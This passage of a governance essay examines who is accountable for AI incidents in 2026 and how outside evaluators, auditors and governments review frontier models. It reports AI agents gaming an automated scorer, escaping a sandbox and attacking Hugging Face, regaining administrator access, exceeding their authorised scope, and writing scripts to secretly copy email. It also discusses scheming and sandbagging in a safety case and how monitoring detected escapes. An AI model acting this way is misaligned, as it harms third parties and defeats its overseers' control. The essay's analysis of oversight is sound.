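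OpenAI's description of the research model also changed. Its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), referred to a more capable "pre-release" model. In August, OpenAI called it a prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference matters because a research prototype may never go through the launch review that a pre-release model is headed for.

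### Independent evidence about the incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the attack grew mainly out of efforts to learn how that scorer worked.

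This evidence about the agents' conduct is strong but has some gaps. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. They reported that all important redactions were disclosed.

It offers almost no evidence about the decisions in the table, however. OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's account for the warnings in May and June and the decision to restart. That account is damaging enough to OpenAI that its main admissions are believable. The greater worry is what it leaves out, such as who else knew about the message board.

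The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the incident in September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel's more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, identifies simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

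The panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so the brief is an informed interpretation rather than a second independent account of what happened. Some critics also question the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. The reported ties are a reason to treat its judgements about the industry with care, although its first conclusion is unfavourable to OpenAI.

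### Managers and "rogue" agents

Commentators disagree about which part of the story matters most. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that words like "rogue" help the company by making the intrusion seem like something the machines did. They want investigators to start with the people who set the goals, loosened the restrictions and restarted the tests. They also say there is no evidence that the agents were beyond control.

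Their emphasis is right for deciding who should be held accountable, since an AI agent can't lose its job or explain itself to a board. But the panel's concern about training still matters. OpenAI's staff also chose the training methods, and if those methods produce agents that evade restrictions, better network security is only part of the remedy. Investigators can examine why the agents behaved as they did and still hold managers responsible for the causes.

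Nguyen and colleagues are also a little unfair about June 27. They mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for that date, but METR counted these on a message board that agents created on July 8. The on-call staff in June saw an earlier and presumably less alarming version. Their advice may still have been negligent, but an investigator should judge it by what the staff could see that day.

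By November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI faced inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Under Thompson's test, people at OpenAI could still be at fault without malice if they should have expected a failure of this kind after June 27.

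Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. That sequence alone doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them, but the firings could still discourage colleagues from raising concerns.

### A new rule for alarms

On June 27, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's most useful change is a new rule for serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

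The company also plans to specify who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. If it does, the next decision like the one made on July 7 will have an identifiable owner.

OpenAI says it tested its new monitoring system on a replay of the July activity, according to Business Today, and that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what the attack looked like. A faster alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test. Detection wasn't the only thing missing that summer, since a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27 and people had investigated it.

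A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. According to OpenAI, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI responded much more cautiously than in June.

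### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, while still investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI determined that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI has said Astra took no part in the intrusion. But in July another model from the same family had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems, so the company had reason to be careful with Astra.

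The written rule requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a more selective response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and left many workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments, though some Astra training and testing met the new standards.

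OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28. It classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. It said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, and that the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests.

Whether this followed the rule depends on how "Critical" and "specified" are interpreted. OpenAI usually treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. By that standard, the obligation to halt began on August 7, and any Astra development after that date needed specified safeguards already in place. On a more lenient reading, the August finding was preliminary, and the stricter requirements for monitoring, alignment and security counted as the specification, so work that met them could continue.

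OpenAI's explanation is closer to the lenient reading. The company said the pauses gave it time to strengthen its research environments, expand monitoring and gather evidence about the models' behaviour before proceeding. It also said it would update the framework to bring these safeguards together. The rule's wording allows this reading, but OpenAI wrote the standard, judged its own work against it and resumed some of that work before formally applying the Critical label.

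The pauses were still real. OpenAI said the stricter requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a cheaper measure. The cause of the restraint is much less clear. The internal finding about Astra, the embarrassment over Hugging Face and the first official inquiries all came within a few weeks, and any one of them might have been enough to prompt it.

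The staff who would normally gather the evidence may also have been changing. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the work to other groups. This needs confirmation from a better source. If it is correct, outsiders should ask who now prepares the reports the Safety Advisory Group relies on.

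### A release that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Of all the cases here, this looks most like a successful internal review. Testers found a problem, and the planned release didn't happen. As with GPT-4o, the worries were about the model's behaviour, and there was no obvious score that would force a delay. But by September, OpenAI could measure how often a model exceeded its authority, which is easier to defend in a meeting than a feeling that something is slightly off.

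The press accounts leave out who objected, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a delay, and whether an executive had first argued for going ahead. It's also unclear whether employees can still use the model now that its public release has been shelved. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI can stop a launch. But OpenAI made it when another incident would have been exceptionally damaging, so it's weaker evidence that the company's procedure would have stopped a launch a year earlier.

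OpenAI's September guidelines for training also call for tamper-proof records of agents' activity and systems that pause a run automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They would therefore not apply to a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, where the question was whether to release a model that OpenAI had already trained.

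### Tests that contractors ran

Responsibility is harder to assign when a dangerous test runs on another organisation's computers. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the misconfigured tests went back to April.

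Meta and Google also had broadly similar misconfigured tests. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Meta and Anthropic both said their models had hacked real systems during predeployment testing.

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to measure how well a model can attack a simulated company. The contractor builds the environment and tells the developer that it has no route to the internet. The developer turns off some of the model's safeguards so that the test will measure its full ability. If the contractor is wrong, the model can now attack real systems. The contractor can then blame the developer for building a model that attacks strangers, while the developer can blame the contractor for leaving the network open.

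Each firm could have run a check that the other couldn't easily do. Before every run, the contractor could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, which takes a few seconds. It could also have set an alarm for any outgoing traffic. Anthropic, the developer, knew much more about the model's abilities and could read its reasoning. It had the evidence in its transcripts for up to three months before it checked them.

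A routine sample would probably have missed the four incidents. If each occupied a single transcript, only about one transcript in 35,000 contained one, and a random check of 1,000 would have had roughly a 3% chance of including any of them. Finding them required a search specifically for contact with the outside world. What happened to Hugging Face gave Anthropic a reason to run that search, but a contract requiring it would be better than relying on an incident elsewhere to prompt it.

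If people should answer for what they control, the contractor is responsible for the open network. But the developer chose the contractor, reduced the safeguards and wanted the result, so it can't transfer all of its accountability by contract. It seems reasonable for the developer to answer to the organisations the model attacked, then recover costs from the contractor if it was at fault. Each firm should have the right to stop a test without the other's consent. Nobody can divide the blame in the actual cases without knowing what each firm promised to check.

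In addition to its disclosure, Anthropic said in a post at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These measures protected third parties but temporarily deprived reviewers of evidence about what the models could do.

Here are the answers to the five questions for all these cases.

| Case | Who had the warning | Who could object | Who decided | What the rules required | Who answered afterwards |
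|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test, 2022 | Users in India, then the joint board | The joint board | Microsoft | The joint board's review first | Microsoft, to journalists, in 2024 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Expert testers | The testers, without a blocking right | OpenAI | Nothing specific to sycophancy | OpenAI, in public posts within days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | An internal team, then on-call staff | On-call staff | OpenAI | Unclear for a research model under test | OpenAI, to several official inquiries |
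| Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's evaluators | The Safety Advisory Group, by recommendation | OpenAI | A halt until safeguards are specified | OpenAI, in public posts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Internal testers | Not public | OpenAI | Not public | No release to answer for |
| Anthropic's outside tests, 2026 | Nobody until Anthropic searched its transcripts | Anthropic and the contractor | Anthropic and the contractor | Isolation from real systems | Anthropic, in public disclosures |

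The column for who decided lists only companies because the public accounts of these cases don't identify the individual who weighed the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would consider their first question unanswered in every row.

### Cases that leave no record

The number of cases in that table is a poor measure of how well internal review works. Each case became public through something unusual, such as a former employee talking to a newspaper, millions of users noticing a change, or a victim detecting an attack, and most reviews probably end without any such event.

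Suppose two companies each develop ten dangerous models over several years. At the first, reviewers catch nine, and the one they miss causes a scandal. At the second, reviewers catch only one. Of the nine they miss, one causes a scandal and eight do harm that nobody traces to the model. If neither company publishes its internal decisions, the public sees one scandal at each and can't tell that the first company's reviewers caught nine times as many dangerous models.

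Successful reviews are particularly hard to see when they happen early. If a safety group persuades a team to change its plans before anyone announces a launch date, journalists may have no cancelled launch to discover. GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because OpenAI had already planned its release.

The same problem affects how people judge individual warnings. We know about the June 27 alert because of what followed, but we don't know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had investigated and correctly dismissed. If they saw 200 alerts a month and all but one were harmless, advising against a stop would usually have been right. That would make the mistake less surprising, though it wouldn't excuse a careless investigation. The number of harmless alerts also affects how disruptive the 30-minute rule is, because each one that staff can't explain in time now interrupts somebody's work.

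Disclosure has increased, which helps. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI that companies and outside researchers have disclosed. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI described six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September and announced a system for disclosing others.

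In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Reporting near misses like this is useful because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. A company that publishes only completed attacks leaves out the cases where something prevented one.

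Voluntary disclosure can make the most candid company look like the most dangerous, because a rival that never searches its transcripts will have nothing to report. To compare companies fairly, outsiders would need to know how many tests each one ran, how many transcripts it searched and for what, how many alerts its staff dismissed, and how many launches changed after an objection. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, states in its summary that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

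## What outside evaluators, auditors and governments can see and stop

A company that reports its own incidents also decides how hard to look for them. Outsiders can check its account only if they can see the evidence, have time to study it and are free to publish what they find. Their judgement is more credible if the company can't cut off their income. To prevent a dangerous launch, they would also need the power to stop it, which the outsiders who see the most evidence usually lack.

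### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasons that a model could do so only if it were as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet both conditions.

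*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders with experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. They worked from public documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

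The six reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims for an argument whose conclusion no remaining doubt could credibly change. Reviewers search each step for "defeaters", reasons it might fail. The six read the safety case separately before discussing it, so that they wouldn't adopt one another's first impressions. They then worked out their own account of how a model inside Google could cause harm, checked the logic and the cited evidence, and wrote three counter-cases against relying on the argument. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because its developers would be tempted to show the opposite.

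Many of the gaps the reviewers found were in how DeepMind defined its claims. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory it would have when used. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment or whether it was only research.

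The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's claim that an AI system supervised much as employees are would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such harm. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody had hidden anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million.

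CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion limit. Both were accidents, and a model trying to cause harm might have to disguise its actions. But in each case, one change that got past ordinary controls was enough to cause the damage, and deceiving a supervisor once is much easier than avoiding detection for months.

The reviewers thought the test results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, and share their analysis of what could go wrong. Developers should also say how long the case remains valid, what observation would invalidate it, and which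 parts they trust least. Trusted reviewers should get controlled access to any evidence that is too sensitive to publish.

This was a demanding standard for a document that may have been exploratory research, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind. The review appeared in April 2026, long after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, so it couldn't have affected the decision to release the model. A faster review seems possible, since six people working full time could do four months' work in about three weeks if the developer answered their questions promptly.

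### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, much more than public documents. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already mastered most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

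The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%. Five of the employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question.

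METR decided that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but its conclusion was right. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. It said that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and might have rated some of the problems as critical if it didn't get enough. Evidence from public use doesn't exist before a launch, so someone reviewing the same documents a week before release should have been much harder to satisfy.

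The review began in March and came out in May, when customers were already using Opus 4.6, so it could not have stopped the launch. It did affect the risk report, since METR expected Anthropic to correct the passage about the missing answer. METR (2026) had also expected the company to revise its earlier report on sabotage by the same model.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review of automated research but didn't use it. It also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact parts of a review but not veto its publication.

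### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. About four weeks after the release, they reported that attackers could routinely bypass the safeguards they had tested. Neither institute said the results had changed Anthropic's plans.

Government testing has had clearer effects on products than on launch dates. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits both governments' testers with security improvements, including stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The American testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and later attacked the released product. They found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent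 and, in about half of their attempts, took control of the computer it was using.

### Embedded evaluators

All these reviewers saw only what a company chose to hand over. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look for things nobody thought to send. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for outside teams with "employee-like access" to check whether AI companies keep to their safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment.

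Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

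OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these agreements differ widely. The main accounts of them are the evaluators' own posts, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the extracts thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

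| Evaluator | What it can see | People or time | Who pays the evaluator | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as the company's own risk assessors do | Six people | METR accepts no payment | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| METR at OpenAI | Training checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from one large training run | Not stated | METR accepts no payment | Not stated |
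| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Six people for four months | Not stated | Redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents | Six weeks from early December | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers computing | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |
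| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Not stated | Plans to publish some findings |

None of the published terms includes a power to stop a launch.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

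Employees may be reluctant to talk to outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information.

OpenAI has told critics that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Those are fair reasons to start with a pilot. But Altman promised more than a pilot, and thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, may come closer because it should include information on how test results affect release decisions. So far, Anthropic has kept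 most of its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has arranged several useful research projects that fall short of what it promised.

At the company that built Model M, an evaluator who could read internal messages might have seen the tester's note about the password file and asked what had happened to the rerun. An evaluator limited to approved contacts and finished results probably wouldn't have seen the note. But employees could read the same messages and still missed the problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. That is a serious limit, though people whose only job is to look for discrepancies have a better chance of finding them than a team preparing a launch.

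Under Transluce's terms, the board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. The directors who can reverse a launch will therefore receive some evidence that management has not filtered.

### Auditors and bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has similar inside access but lacks the inspectors' powers. Legally, it is closer to a company's auditor, who examines the books by agreement and gives an opinion. An auditor can badly damage a company by refusing to approve its accounts, but can't order it to change anything.

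A bank supervisor can demand documents without the bank's invitation, order the bank to correct a weakness and restrict its business until it does. The main supervisor of America's national banks also has a safer income, because it charges compulsory fees that a bank can't withhold after a bad report. A supervisor with similar powers over AI could have ordered the company to finish the ten-hour rerun before releasing Model M, whereas an auditor might have described the missing rerun in a report several months later.

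Financial ties can compromise outside reviewers even when they are honest. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two firms already run a joint business group. Accenture is a poor choice by the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

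An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR takes no money for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that disliked METR's findings could refuse to renew that access, which might hurt METR more than losing a fee would.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) proposes a body somewhere between an auditor and a supervisor. The AI company would fund it irrevocably, and its members would serve fixed terms. It would publish reasoned decisions, some binding and some advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. Yoshino and Lemos belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to judge disputes about content on its platforms. The board has issued more than 200 binding decisions.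 By the board's count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations.

Restoring a deleted post is a small concession for Meta compared with postponing a flagship model, so that record doesn't show that an AI company would accept binding decisions about launches. But a company could start with something narrower, such as letting an outside body decide whether a doubtful threshold test needs repeating.

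A company with an independent internal body could also let that body choose the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not done so. Under Anthropic's own programme, SecureBio is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Even a real supervisor can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't pressed it hard enough to fix them.

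### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose in a public report how far outside evaluators helped assess its risks. They normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. The law doesn't require developers to undergo audits or get permission to launch a model.

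*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check what they say. The checking is less developed, and according to the report, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows much the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state agency that supervises banks. The bill legislators first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include the ban.

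Illinois has gone further on checking by requiring frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the audit checks only whether the company followed its procedures, Model M would pass, because the evaluation team did run the one-hour test. The auditor would also have to ask whether one hour was long enough to discover the problem.

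AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. It argues that an audit is credible only if the auditor has deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors can also protect their tests by keeping them secret from the company. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it couldn't have prepared a model for those particular questions.

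The European Commission has the widest legal powers over general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. It can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code where necessary. It can also order safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU code's rules on internal roles should help the Commission find the people who can answer its questions.

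These powers resemble a bank supervisor's, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, and a withdrawal order comes too late for a model whose weights are already public.

### Washington's review and the Anthropic suspension

The voluntary government reviews of up to thirty days stem from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which put a group led by the National Security Agency in charge of developing the framework. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep the framework secret.

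The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. De Mooy describes a process that had run informally for eight weeks, without published criteria or set deadlines. In De Mooy's account, companies probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks during that period. About 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, but the government had not published how it chose them.

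In June, the same government showed that it could stop a model without using the review. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed both under export controls. TechCentral reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

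Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight. The shutdown lasted nineteen days according to De Mooy and two weeks according to TechCentral. Anthropic complained that the negotiations had no rules, protocol or playbook.

The flaw may have been serious, and a government that learns of a dangerous one should be able to act quickly, but the government handled this badly. Nobody outside could compare the evidence with a published standard, and hospitals or banks that relied on the models had no warning. Anthropic's claim about rival models also deserved a public answer, because switching off one company's product does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

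The suspension had consequences, which makes it a stronger form of accountability than most that AI companies face. But accountability also requires a chance to explain and be judged on the explanation. De Mooy would add a written decision with reasons, redacted only to protect specific security secrets, and a right of appeal to another government authority.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The government has no legal way to enforce it. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, but Altman's promise of employee-like access earlier that month went further than the accord does.

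### Proposals for a permanent body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and most of its board would be independent technical experts. The body would have up to thirty days before a model's release to test it for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

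The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Its main advantage is that such a body could start work before Congress acted and hire specialists at salaries a government department might not match. Its tests would also follow a published protocol, so developers would know better what to expect than Anthropic did in June.

Amodei agrees with Hassabis that outsiders should test models before release, but he wants a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe ones. He compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, though that agency has delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers. An agency would have clearer authority and could answer to Congress and the courts, but it would take longer to create and might struggle to recruit people who understand the newest models.

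A bipartisan House proposal called the FRONTIER Act would require the leading developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports it, according to Rubio-Licht. The Act could give evaluators a legal right to access instead of leaving companies to decide whether to grant it, but a company might still ignore what they found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside tests also need agreed measurements, a way to report failures to the people affected and an obligation to fix those failures.

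The best choice is probably to combine the two main plans. A technical body could develop and run the tests, and a public agency could set the acceptable level of risk and decide whether to block a model, since both decisions depend on values as well as facts.

### Capture, secrecy, delay and cover

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the industry it oversees. Industry funding can cause this, so a standards body should collect compulsory fees under a formula that companies can't change. Jobs in the industry can also cause it. *Trust but Verify* discloses that a member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. That doesn't discredit the report, and banning such moves would leave few experts available. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would be a reasonable compromise, and OpenAI's protocols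 for embedded assessors have a section on "cool off periods".

Having only a few evaluators creates a different risk, even if all of them are independent. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covers Google and Meta. This lets METR notice patterns that no single company could see alone, but a flaw in its methods could cause it to miss the same danger at every company. A second organisation could help catch such errors by checking some of the same models with different methods.

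Government can also capture a review. TechCentral quotes a warning from the R Street Institute, a think tank, that officials could use export controls against any company that "becomes inconvenient". Hassabis's proposal would leave those controls in place. An independent board would protect companies only if officials had to follow its procedure, or at least explain publicly why they had not.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed list of what a model knows about weapons would be dangerous. De Mooy compares AI review with ordinary export controls. For decades the government published the performance limits at which those controls applied and kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish which abilities trigger an AI review, how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. But the administration reportedly told its main civilian testing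 centre to stop publishing its assessments, which goes far beyond protecting technical secrets.

If one model in twenty is dangerous, as in the earlier example, outside review will delay nineteen safe models by up to thirty days each for every dangerous one that reviewers get a chance to catch. The delay is much shorter if outsiders test while the company finishes its own checks. Thirty days is enough to repeat a threshold test, but METR took two months to review one section of Anthropic's report, so a full review should begin well before the launch date.

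De Mooy wants a fixed time limit on government review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government cites a legal power to continue. This would prevent indefinite holds, but a developer could use up the time by answering questions slowly. The time limit should therefore start only once the developer has handed over everything on a published list.

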